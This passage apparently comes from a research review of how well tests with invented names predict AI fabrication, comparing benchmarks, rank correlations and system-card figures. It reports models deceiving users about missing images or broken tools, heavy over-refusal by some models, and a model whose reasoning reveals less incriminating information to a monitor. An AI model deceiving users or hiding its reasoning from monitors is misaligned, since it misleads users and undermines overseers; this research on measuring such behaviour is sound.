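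Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same 39,969 programming questions to five newer models. About half the questions came from the website Stack Overflow, and language models wrote the rest. He checked the names in the answers against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. His figures for all answers include refusals, so the last column below adjusts them to leave refusals out.

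| Model | Refusals | Invented names, share of packages mentioned | Answers with an invented name, share of all | Same, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.14% |

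GPT-5.4-mini has the highest fabrication rate of the five models as a share of packages mentioned, but the lowest as a share of all answers, because it refused almost a third of the questions. Its rate is in the middle when refusals are excluded. Churilov counts empty answers and answers without usable code as refusals, so not all of them are admissions of ignorance. Whether a probe ranks these models correctly depends on which of the three rankings it should match.

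Tests in which models supply the names can also give conflicting results. Haiku 4.5 invented fewer packages than Sonnet 4.6 here, but it did much worse than Sonnet 4.5 on HalluHard's programming questions. The comparison is inexact because the Sonnet versions differ and HalluHard also counts invented functions, which were more common than invented packages.

The names that models invent often differ from those in probes. *HALoGEN* searched large text collections for packages that eight older models had invented, and found between 38% and 72% of each model's names there. The researchers traced some of these names to discontinued packages, parts of other packages, and files that programmers had written for their own projects. In an earlier version of Churilov's work, 26 of the names counted as invented by all five models were correct names for importing real packages.

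These names do not belong to real packages, but they may well have appeared in the model's training data. If so, abstaining on unfamiliar names would not prevent the model from giving them. Jung and Gonen discarded every candidate name that appeared in their corpus, so PhantomBench excludes false names of this kind.

The wording of the request also has a large effect. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models gave invented or suspicious package names for 0–10% of routine requests, but for 40–73% of prompts designed to bait them into doing so. About half of the names the researchers' detector flagged belonged to real packages, mostly low-quality lookalikes of popular ones. A developer who tested only with bait prompts would overestimate how often the model invents packages in ordinary coding.

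### Results for the same models on both kinds of test

*HALoGEN* comes closest to testing the same models on both fictitious entities and open requests for references. In one task, the user asks about a famous meeting between two historical figures whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. In another, the user asks for academic references that support a claim. The benchmark includes results for 14 models from 2024 or earlier.

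In the published results, the rank correlation between how often the models accepted an invented meeting and the share of their references that did not exist is 0.26. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The smallest and largest Llama 2 models rejected practically every invented meeting, but they answered more than 80% of the requests for references, and about three-quarters of the references they gave did not exist.

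Neither task fits exactly. The people in the meetings are famous, so a model can reject the question by knowing when they lived, without noticing an unfamiliar name. The requests for references are about false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure COVID-19, so they also contain something to reject. This should make the two tasks more alike than a probe and an ordinary request for sources.

Fan and colleagues also gave some of their models both the short questions with invented names and the three-turn conversations, but they do not report a correlation. Thinking made GPT-5.2 abstain more on the short questions and lowered its average in the conversations by five points. It made DeepSeek abstain less and raised its average by one point. This fits the idea that results on the two tests move together, but there are only two comparisons, and thinking can improve an answer in ways unrelated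 to abstaining.

### A shared readiness to admit ignorance

Supporters of probes could reply that both tests depend on the same tendency to admit ignorance, so a model that declines to describe an invented species would also decline when it cannot recall a suitable paper. Models can decline even when a request contains no unfamiliar name. Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, and Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%.

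Refusal rates on the two *HALoGEN* tasks have a rank correlation of only 0.03 across models, which suggests that this readiness is not general. Much of the disagreement comes from Alpaca, an early model that declined 97% of requests for references but accepted 87% of the invented meetings. Without Alpaca, the correlation is 0.29, which is still weak.

Newer models show a similar contrast. GPT-OSS-20B declined more than half the questions in *KGHaluBench*, which all name a real entity. But Topaz and colleagues tested two models from the same GPT-OSS family, which declined fewer than 3% of requests for references and fabricated 78.6% and 89.2% of the time. The prompts and settings were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model family that often declines questions about named entities seems to make up references readily.

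A good probe score might be more useful as a sign that a model can check its answer after writing it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes a check by Agrawal and colleagues, who asked a model indirect questions about its own references and looked at whether the answers were consistent. The check reduced the false discovery rate, the share of accepted references that are false, by 20–30%. It presents the model with a name the model generated as if a user had supplied it, so a model that is good at rejecting invented names may also be good at catching its own.

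Developers could test this by collecting references that a model has fabricated and asking the same model about them in a new conversation. If models with low false acceptance rates on a probe also rejected more of their own fabrications, the probe could help predict how well this check would work. The probe would still not measure how often a model fabricates references when nobody runs the check.

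## Whether models rank the same on probes and on factual benchmarks

A probe would help a buyer choose between models if the model with the lowest false acceptance rate also gave the fewest wrong answers to factual questions. HalluLens makes it possible to check this because Bang and colleagues tested the same 13 models, all from 2024, on invented names, short questions about real subjects, and requests for longer answers.

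### Thirteen models on three tasks

The short questions come from 5,000 Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty. Bang and colleagues rated a page as easier if it was more central in Wikipedia's network of links, using centrality as a rough guide to how often the page's content appears in training data. A language model wrote a question and an answer for each page, and 97.2% of the answers in a sample were correct.

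The 250 prompts for longer answers include a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. These prompts come only from the five easier levels, because models might decline too many questions about obscure pages. The evaluation splits each answer into claims and compares them with Wikipedia.

The table starts with the model that accepted the fewest invented names. The wrong-answer column is what remains after subtracting refusals and correct answers.

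| Model | Invented names accepted | Short questions refused | Short questions correct | Short questions wrong | Wrong, as share of answers given | Unsupported claims in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 48.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 52.0% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% |
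| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 18.4% | 65.6% | 78.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 19.0% | 24.4% | 56.2% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 51.3% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.1% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 19.2% | 25.6% | 55.2% | 68.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 45.2% | 29.0% |
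| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 55.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5% | 1.1% | 24.2% | 74.7% | 75.5% | 61.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 74.9% | 81.2% | 60.6% |

### The rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks:

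ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For example, Qwen 2.5 14B ranks fourth on invented names but tenth on wrong answers to the short questions, so its d is −6. In table order, the 13 differences are −1, 1, 0, −6, 0, 2, −2, 2, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 60, so ρ = 1 − 360/2,184 = 0.84.

The same calculation for the other measures gives the results below. Models are ranked from best to worst on every measure except refusals, so a positive figure means models with better probe scores also tended to do better on that measure.

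| Compared with the false acceptance rate | Sum of d² | ρ | Approximate 95% range | ρ without the Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: wrong answers, share of all questions | 60 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Short questions: correct minus wrong | 114 | 0.69 | 0.15 to 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Short questions: wrong answers, share of answers given | 140 | 0.62 | 0.04 to 0.88 | 0.51 |
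| Long answers: unsupported claims | 190 | 0.48 | −0.13 to 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Short questions: correct answers | 346 | 0.05 | −0.52 to 0.58 | −0.12 |
| Short questions: refusals, fewest to most | 664 | −0.82 | −0.96 to −0.42 | −0.75 |

The ranges are wide and should probably be wider, because they were calculated as if the 13 models were independent, but the models come from only six families. Narrowing the range around 0.62 to roughly 0.5 to 0.7 would take about 150 models, even if they were all independent.

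The probe does best at predicting how many of the short questions a model gets wrong. Of the 78 pairs of models, it puts 66 in the right order. Half of the 12 mistakes involve Qwen 2.5 14B.

The probe predicts performance on the long answers much less well, and most of the correlation between the two comes from the two Mistral models, which did badly on both tasks. Eight of the 13 models refused fewer than 5% of the long prompts. When models rarely refuse, the share of unsupported claims depends mainly on what they know and how carefully they write, and the probe doesn't test either directly.

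### Refusing more or being right more often

The probe mainly reflects how often models refuse, not how often they are right when they answer. Models that refused more of the short questions accepted fewer invented names. They also tended to be right more often when they did answer (ρ = −0.51 between refusals and the share of given answers that were wrong).

A partial correlation estimates how much of the link with wrong answers would remain if all the models refused equally often:

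(0.615 − 0.824 × 0.511) / √((1 − 0.824²) × (1 − 0.511²)) ≈ 0.40

Thirteen models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.40 from zero. HalluLens therefore gives fairly good evidence that models with lower false acceptance rates give fewer wrong answers overall, but little evidence that the answers they do give are more reliable.

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 14B are a real case of the reversal between the hypothetical models A and B. A buyer using the probe would choose Qwen, which accepted 29.6% of invented names compared with GPT-4o's 42.3%. But Qwen got 65.6% of the short questions wrong, compared with 43.3% for GPT-4o. Qwen refused more often, but GPT-4o answered many more of the questions correctly.

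The refusals were at least partly selective, however. Llama 3.1 8B refused far more of the short questions than three other models with seven to nine billion parameters (Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). It gave 4 to 10 percentage points fewer correct answers, but 50 to 67 points fewer wrong ones. If all four models could answer about the same number of questions correctly, nearly all of Llama's extra refusals replaced wrong answers. Bang and colleagues also found that Llama and Claude models refused more often on the hardest questions, as a selective model should.

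Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 both have 70 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the differences between them. Llama 3.3, the newer model, refused 20.0% of the short questions, down from 52.0% for Llama 3.1. Its share of wrong answers was 22 percentage points higher and its share of correct answers was 10 points higher, so some users might still prefer it. Its false acceptance rate on the probe was 17 points higher, which correctly indicated that it was less cautious, but the probe could not measure the gain in correct answers.

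### The choice of invented names

The average false acceptance rate combines HalluLens's two subtasks, one of which predicts wrong answers to the short questions better than the other. The rank correlation is 0.91 for the invented businesses, events and products, and 0.63 for the invented species and medicines. The two subtasks correlate with each other at only 0.73.

The difference could be due to chance with so few models. The medicine questions may also partly measure something else, since the Gemma models refused to discuss real medicines too. Models may also have learned to treat Latin names differently. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 69.1% of the invented species and medicines but only 10.4% of the invented businesses, events and products.

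Different benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. On PhantomBench, the false acceptance rate, averaged over four kinds of question, was 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16.5% for Gemma 2 9B. On HalluLens the order was reversed, with Qwen at 49.4% and Gemma at 40.1%. Qwen also gave more wrong answers to the short questions, so a buyer who relied on PhantomBench would have picked the less reliable model. PhantomBench questions are about particular details, such as a date, while HalluLens questions call for a general description, which may give a model like Qwen more opportunity to make things up.

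### Larger models

If probes and factual tests measured the same ability, larger models should improve on both. *HALoGEN* allows a comparison because it divides its nine tasks by whether the model should answer. Six are response-based, such as writing biographies, summarising news articles and recommending software packages. Three are refusal-based, such as describing a meeting that could not have happened or listing more items than exist (for example, two continents whose names contain the letter "v").

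On four of the six response-based tasks, the larger Llama models generally hallucinated less than the smaller ones. The improvement was clearest for biographies, where the share of unsupported claims fell from 51% for Llama 2 7B to 34% for Llama 2 70B. But on yes-or-no questions that also asked for a justification, the hallucination rate rose from 57% for the 7B model to 84% for the 70B model, which left the average over all six tasks almost unchanged.

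The refusal-based tasks showed no similar trend. Llama 2 answered 44% of the prompts it should have declined at 7 billion parameters, 67% at 13 billion and 54% at 70 billion. Llama 3 answered 45% at 8 billion and 43% at 70 billion.

Jung and Gonen tested more model sizes on smaller sets of their invented terms and entities. The table gives average false acceptance rates for questions that ask whether the term or entity exists, and for questions that assume it exists and ask about its meaning, date or place.

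| Model | Does it exist? | Presupposing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.9% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 3.2% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 12.3% | 58.0% |
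| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1% | 25.2% |

Qwen 3 improved steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model was almost as bad as the smallest on questions that presupposed an invented concept was real. Llama 3 70B did more than three times as badly as the 8B model on these questions, although it was slightly better when asked directly whether a concept existed. The larger models could often recognise an invented concept, but less reliably when the question assumed it was real.

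In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 became more knowledgeable between 8 and 70 billion parameters but did worse on the probe. From 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 48% to 37% to 27%, while the false acceptance rate on the probe rose from 13% to 24% and then fell to 7%. Wrong answers as a share of all the short questions also rose, from 8% to 18%, because the 70B model refused far fewer questions than the 8B model, and then fell to 12% at 405B. The 70B model's worse probe score therefore correctly indicated that it would give more wrong answers than the 8B model, though it also gave more than three times as many correct ones.

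Training a model on a specialist subject has similarly mixed effects. Jung and Gonen found that MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral accepted 76%, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model it came from. SaulLM, a legal model, accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for general Mistral. A hospital or law firm therefore cannot assume that a specialist model will be better at spotting invented terms in its field.

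### Reasoning models

In PhantomBench, models trained to reason before answering did well when asked whether an invented concept existed but badly when the question assumed that it did. With its reasoning effort set to low, GPT-OSS-20B accepted about 4% of the concepts when asked whether they existed and 63% when the question assumed they did.

More reasoning did not make this worse, and at medium effort the rate for presupposing questions fell to 46%. However, the model often ran out of space before finishing at medium or high effort, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers, so the two settings may not cover the same mix of concepts. They also did not test the same models before and after reasoning training, so other differences between the models could explain some of the gap.

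In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with the models they came from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, a version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The test brought together 20 datasets of questions that models should sometimes decline, for example because the question has no known answer, rests on a false premise or leaves out necessary information. The reasoning versions abstained less often on questions they should have declined, by an average of 24%.

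The training made s1.1 more accurate than the original Qwen model in maths and science, but s1.1 abstained much less when a problem lacked information and often invented the missing details. A longer reasoning limit generally raised its accuracy further without improving abstention. The model sometimes expressed doubt in its written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training rewards a definite answer too strongly.

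Reasoning training can therefore raise a model's rank on accuracy while lowering its rank on abstention. It is less clear how far this applies to invented names, because the 24% is an average over all 20 datasets, most of which test other reasons to abstain. Only one, ALCUNA, is built around artificial entities.

The version of *AbstentionBench* published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, repeats the 24% figure. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the general conclusion. It compares six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and reports a larger gap between performance on answerable and unanswerable questions in the reasoning models. Again, the unanswerable questions lacked necessary information and did not involve invented names.

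Kirichenko and colleagues also found that model size made almost no difference to abstention, but this result needs more caution. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) audits the benchmark and concludes that label errors make methods look more alike than they are. The same errors could hide a modest effect of size. The audit also found that abstention scores changed by only a few points between models with 4 and 32 billion parameters, and that what a model was trained to distinguish mattered more.

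The effect of reasoning may also have changed since these models came out. Kirichenko and colleagues already saw mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, and Fan and colleagues found that thinking made the later GPT-5.2 abstain more. A buyer should test the reasoning setting they intend to use, because they can't tell from a model's name or accuracy whether reasoning will make it abstain more or less.

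### How a correlation across models can mislead

More capable models may simply do better on both a probe and a factual test, and the averages in *HALoGEN* may show this. Across 14 models, the share of refusal-based prompts a model answered has a rank correlation of 0.60 with its hallucination score on the response-based tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were the top two models on both measures, and without them the correlation drops to 0.36.

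Skill at reading could have the same effect in tests that use documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a test with questions about facts that are in a supplied collection of documents and facts that are not. GLM-4.5 answered 96.7% of the first kind of question correctly and made up answers to 2.1% of the second. Llama 3.1 70B answered 86.3% of the first kind correctly and made up answers to 38.8% of the second. A model that is good at reading will both find the facts that are there and recognize when one is missing, so this result does not show that the same models would do well on both kinds of question from memory.

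General capability is a less convincing explanation for the HalluLens results. If it explained the correlation of 0.84, models with better probe scores should also have answered more of the short questions correctly, but the correlation between probe scores and correct answers was only 0.05.

A general tendency to refuse explains the HalluLens results better. A probe that detects refusals is still useful to a buyer who only wants fewer false statements, since refusing is a legitimate way to avoid them. But if the buyer also needs answers, the correlation could mislead them into choosing a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which answered fewer than one in five of the short questions.

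For this reason, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends that researchers report abstention rates next to accuracy. It points out that current leaderboards do not distinguish a model with 85% accuracy that abstains 5% of the time from one with the same accuracy that abstains 40% of the time.

Leaderboards that deduct points for wrong answers, such as AA-Omniscience, take abstention into account, but a single net score still mixes knowledge with caution. In HalluLens, correct answers minus wrong answers correlated at 0.69 with the probe, compared with 0.05 for correct answers alone and 0.84 for wrong answers alone. Separate figures for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals would be more informative when comparing current models on invented names and obscure facts.

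A probe cannot rank models that all score close to zero, even when they differ on factual benchmarks. In *HALoGEN*, four models each accepted almost none of the invented meetings, but the share of unsupported claims in their biographies of real people was 13% for GPT-4, 34% for Llama 2 70B, 35% for Llama 3 70B and 51% for Llama 2 7B.

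## Fabrication measured in real use

The most direct way to measure how often a model fabricates for real users is to check its answers to their questions. AI companies can do this because they have access to users' conversations. OpenAI has published several sets of results in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models to describe how it tested them.

### OpenAI's checks on production traffic

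For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested four models with web browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model, which also had web access, looked for major and minor factual errors in the answers. The tested models were two fast models, GPT-4o and its successor gpt-5-main, and two reasoning models, o3 and its successor gpt-5-thinking.

The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is calculated from the first and third.

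| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

Gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer incorrect claims per response than o3, and only 6% fewer correct ones. Gpt-5-main made 38% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but also 13% fewer correct ones, so part of its improvement may come from giving less information. A test with invented names might miss both changes, because it counts refusals and these models still made six or seven correct claims per response.

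Human reviewers agreed with the grader about 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right and had caught errors the humans missed. But if those claims were a random sample, the 25% disagreement is more than five times an error rate of 4.5%. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, since any bias in the grader should affect all four models.

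The grader can also check only what is on the web. It can look up the date of a treaty, but it may find nothing to refute a made-up detail about a little-known painter. The production rates could therefore leave out some of the fabrication that probes are supposed to predict.

### Other tests of the same models

The card's sections on hallucination and deception give no separate score for invented names. In the closest tests, something else is missing, such as an image or a working browser. The table compares how much several measures improved from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

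| Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production prompts: incorrect claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| SimpleQA, no web: wrong answers | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| AbstentionBench: failures to abstain | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| Questions about a missing image: deceptive answers | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Tasks with a broken browsing tool: deceptive answers | 61% | 11% | 82% |

All five measures improved, but by very different amounts. On three other sets of prompts, which asked for biographies and for detailed answers about objects and concepts, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3. On production prompts, its error rate was 2.8 times lower. Any of these tests would have correctly predicted that gpt-5-thinking would do better in production, but not by how much.

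Training may explain some of the differences. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing content or disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The model improved most on the two tests most like this training, and far less on AbstentionBench, which covers many other reasons for abstaining. Training on invented names could likewise improve a probe score much more than it reduces fabrication in other situations.

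*Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compares GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.1 Thinking, and this comparison is less favourable to tests of this kind. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This includes made-up facts and citations, overconfident answers and false reports about what tools returned.

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
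|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had previously led to deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Deception in production fell by almost 80%, while the model became much more likely to answer questions about images it had not received. A prediction based on the missing-image test would have been wrong about the direction of the change in production.

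OpenAI found that strict instructions such as "Only output an integer" caused part of the increase, because GPT-5.2 followed the instruction instead of saying that the image was missing. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that models described invented subjects far more often when told to answer in a short phrase. A test that demands a short answer may therefore measure how closely a model follows format instructions as well as how readily it fabricates.

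This is only indirect evidence about probes, because a missing image is different from an invented name and deception covers more than fabrication. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors on a separate measure, factual errors in answers to production prompts.

The 1.6% comes from live traffic in an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users. A monitoring model checked samples of GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs of deception. This can reveal when GPT-5.2 knowingly makes something up, but probably not when it makes a mistake without any sign of doubt.

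The method may also become less reliable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A monitor that reads this reasoning could therefore find a lower rate partly because the reasoning reveals less.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says Anthropic tested the model for factual hallucinations and resistance to false premises. On nearly every honesty measure, the model had the best results of any Claude model tested. When a new model improves on almost everything, it is hard to tell whether one measure predicts another or the model is just better overall.

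### Different rates for the same model

Published error rates can differ widely even for a single model. In the original GPT-5 card, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had at least one major error. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card puts those rates at 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. If Aigazine's figures are right, the rate per claim fell by about three quarters while the rate per response rose by about half. An update to the model alone seems unlikely to explain both changes, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims.

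In its launch post for GPT-5.2, OpenAI notes that it set reasoning effort to the maximum available and switched search on. Users who choose a faster setting, or developers whose products do not use search, could see different error rates. OpenAI also warns that the models checking for errors can make mistakes.

The choice of questions makes an even larger difference. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% on production prompts in each of five areas, including law and regulation. Fan and colleagues found a rate of 35.6% for the same model, also with search, on HalluHard's legal questions. They wrote difficult questions and counted a claim as a hallucination if its cited source did not support it, whereas OpenAI used ordinary prompts and looked for factual errors, so neither rate would be a sensible estimate of the other.

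### Errors that people notice

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second, especially at settings with very little reasoning.

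OpenAI warns that these are not production rates, because it chose conversations where errors were especially likely. This selection could also exaggerate the difference between models. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, that model would be at a disadvantage, since it is more likely to repeat those errors than another model is to make them.

Also, users can flag only the errors they notice. Most readers would not spot near misses like the ones Monperrus found in his own biography. Flagged conversations therefore probably underrepresent errors about obscure people and things.

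The size of the improvement also depends on how prompts are selected. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of published claims, records both results.

Court filings that cite invented cases, and published papers that cite invented references, are public evidence that fabrication causes harm. The number of known cases depends on how much people use models for this work and how often someone catches the error:

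known cases = documents written with a model's help × share containing a fabrication × share of those caught

A hundred known cases could come from 10,000 documents if 2% contained a fabrication and people caught half of those. They could also come from 100,000 documents if 1% contained one and people caught a tenth. The number of known cases can rise even while models are improving. Many cases also can't be matched to a particular model, so they help little in checking whether a probe ranks models correctly.

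Known cases can still provide good test questions, as they did for Topaz and colleagues. Like OpenAI's flagged conversations, they let researchers compare models on errors that really happened, but not estimate how common such errors are.

### Names from real conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies can use public collections of conversations instead of production traffic. In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took names from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between users and chatbots. They used language models to pick out proper nouns from English messages and removed names with more than one meaning. After a further check for web pages, 7,917 names remained, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page among their sources.

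For each name, the researchers asked 15 models, "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?" They split the answers into claims and checked them against web pages they had collected through Google. All the models made more unsupported claims about entities without Wikipedia pages. This is good evidence that the obscure real entities people bring up in conversations lead models to fabricate.

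However, only the names came from users. Someone who mentioned a company while asking for help with a cover letter may never have wanted a description of it. The question is much like those in HalluLens, so the study is closer to a test with real names than to a measurement of ordinary conversations.

People were one of the largest categories, and most models did worse on them than on other subjects. For Mistral 7B, 41.1% of claims about people were unsupported, compared with 14.0% of claims about computing. For GPT-4o, the figures were 11.8% and 6.1%. Neither HalluLens nor PhantomBench uses invented people's names, so a good score on either may be weak evidence of how well a model handles one of the most common and difficult kinds of question.

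Zhao and colleagues also recorded how often each model declined to answer. Among ten models without web search, those that declined more often tended to have a smaller share of unsupported claims, with a correlation of 0.53. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.9. These figures leave out Gemini 1.5 Pro because its response rate and claim count are identical to Llama 3 70B's in the published table, which looks like a copying error.

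Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest share of unsupported claims (6.6%) but declined 27.4% of the requests. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share (7.7%) and declined only 4.5%. On a stricter score, which gave a point only if a model answered and every claim was correct, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored highest. A buyer's choice would therefore depend on how much they minded refusals, as with the HalluLens results.

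### A benchmark compared with a deployed service

In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared their own benchmark with errors from a working financial chatbot. The benchmark tests how well models detect errors in conversations about Korean finance. The chatbot retrieves relevant documents before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

In an internal field test, human assessors reviewed 2,265 of the chatbot's responses and flagged 960 for problems of any kind, including outdated documents. The researchers examined 434 of the flagged responses in detail and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. If the same share applies to all 960, about 21.9% of the 2,265 responses contained a hallucination.

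That estimate assumes that the examined cases were typical of all flagged responses and that the assessors missed no hallucinations. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the other flagged responses contained a hallucination and 33.1% if all of them did.

The researchers use "hallucination" broadly enough to include refusing to answer when the documents contain the answer. They use "false acceptance" to mean answering a question that the documents do not answer, even if the question is about something real. The table compares the chatbot's hallucinations with those of two models that answered 404 questions from the benchmark.

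| Kind of hallucination | Deployed chatbot | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the documents or conversation | 20.1% | 4.2% | 14.7% |
| Adds unsupported information | 36.6% | 1.9% | 13.2% |
| Does not address the question | 9.4% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Refuses although the answer is there | 4.9% | 86.9% | 4.4% |
| Answers although the answer is missing | 29.0% | 6.5% | 64.7% |
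| Number of hallucinations | 224 | 214 | 68 |

All five kinds of hallucination occurred in the deployed chatbot, so the benchmark covers real problems. But neither GPT-4o nor Gemini produced them in similar proportions. Contradicting the documents or adding unsupported information accounted for more than half of the chatbot's hallucinations, but only 6.1% of GPT-4o's and 27.9% of Gemini's.

Cho and colleagues deliberately included a more even mix of errors in the benchmark, and they describe it as a stress test rather than a copy of real use. A test with invented names is much narrower because it covers only one way a model can answer when it should not. It could measure that problem fairly and still miss most of the errors users see.

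### What users ask about

To turn a probe score into an overall fabrication rate, a developer would need to know the mix of queries users send, which the available studies show only roughly.

The 52% figure from WildChat suggests that obscure entities are common in conversations, but it is a share of distinct names, so a famous person mentioned a thousand times counts the same as a local company mentioned once. The share of queries about entities without Wikipedia pages is probably below 52%, especially since many messages contain no name at all.

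WildChat could also help estimate how often users ask about nonexistent things. Zhao and colleagues dropped a name when a search for it found no usable web pages, because they had nothing to check the answers against. The dropped names probably included misspellings and characters from users' own stories, as well as private individuals and very obscure businesses. Someone could sort a sample by hand to estimate how many did not exist.

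False acceptances made up 29.0% of the financial chatbot's hallucinations, or about 6.4% of all its responses if the estimated hallucination rate of 21.9% is right. In that case, at least about 6.4% of the questions had no answer in the documents it retrieved. If the chatbot correctly declined half of such questions, they would make up about 12.7% of all questions.

Some of those questions may have been about financial products that do not exist, but others were probably about real products that the documents did not cover. The 6.4% is therefore a rough upper limit on this service's false acceptances caused by nonexistent things.

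Companies with production data could measure the mix of names in users' prompts more directly. OpenAI already uses a language model to sort production prompts into topics such as law, finance and current events. A similar classifier could pick out prompts that name a particular person, product or work, and a search could show which names are hard to find. People would still need to check a sample, because search can miss things that exist.

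### How web search changes the comparison

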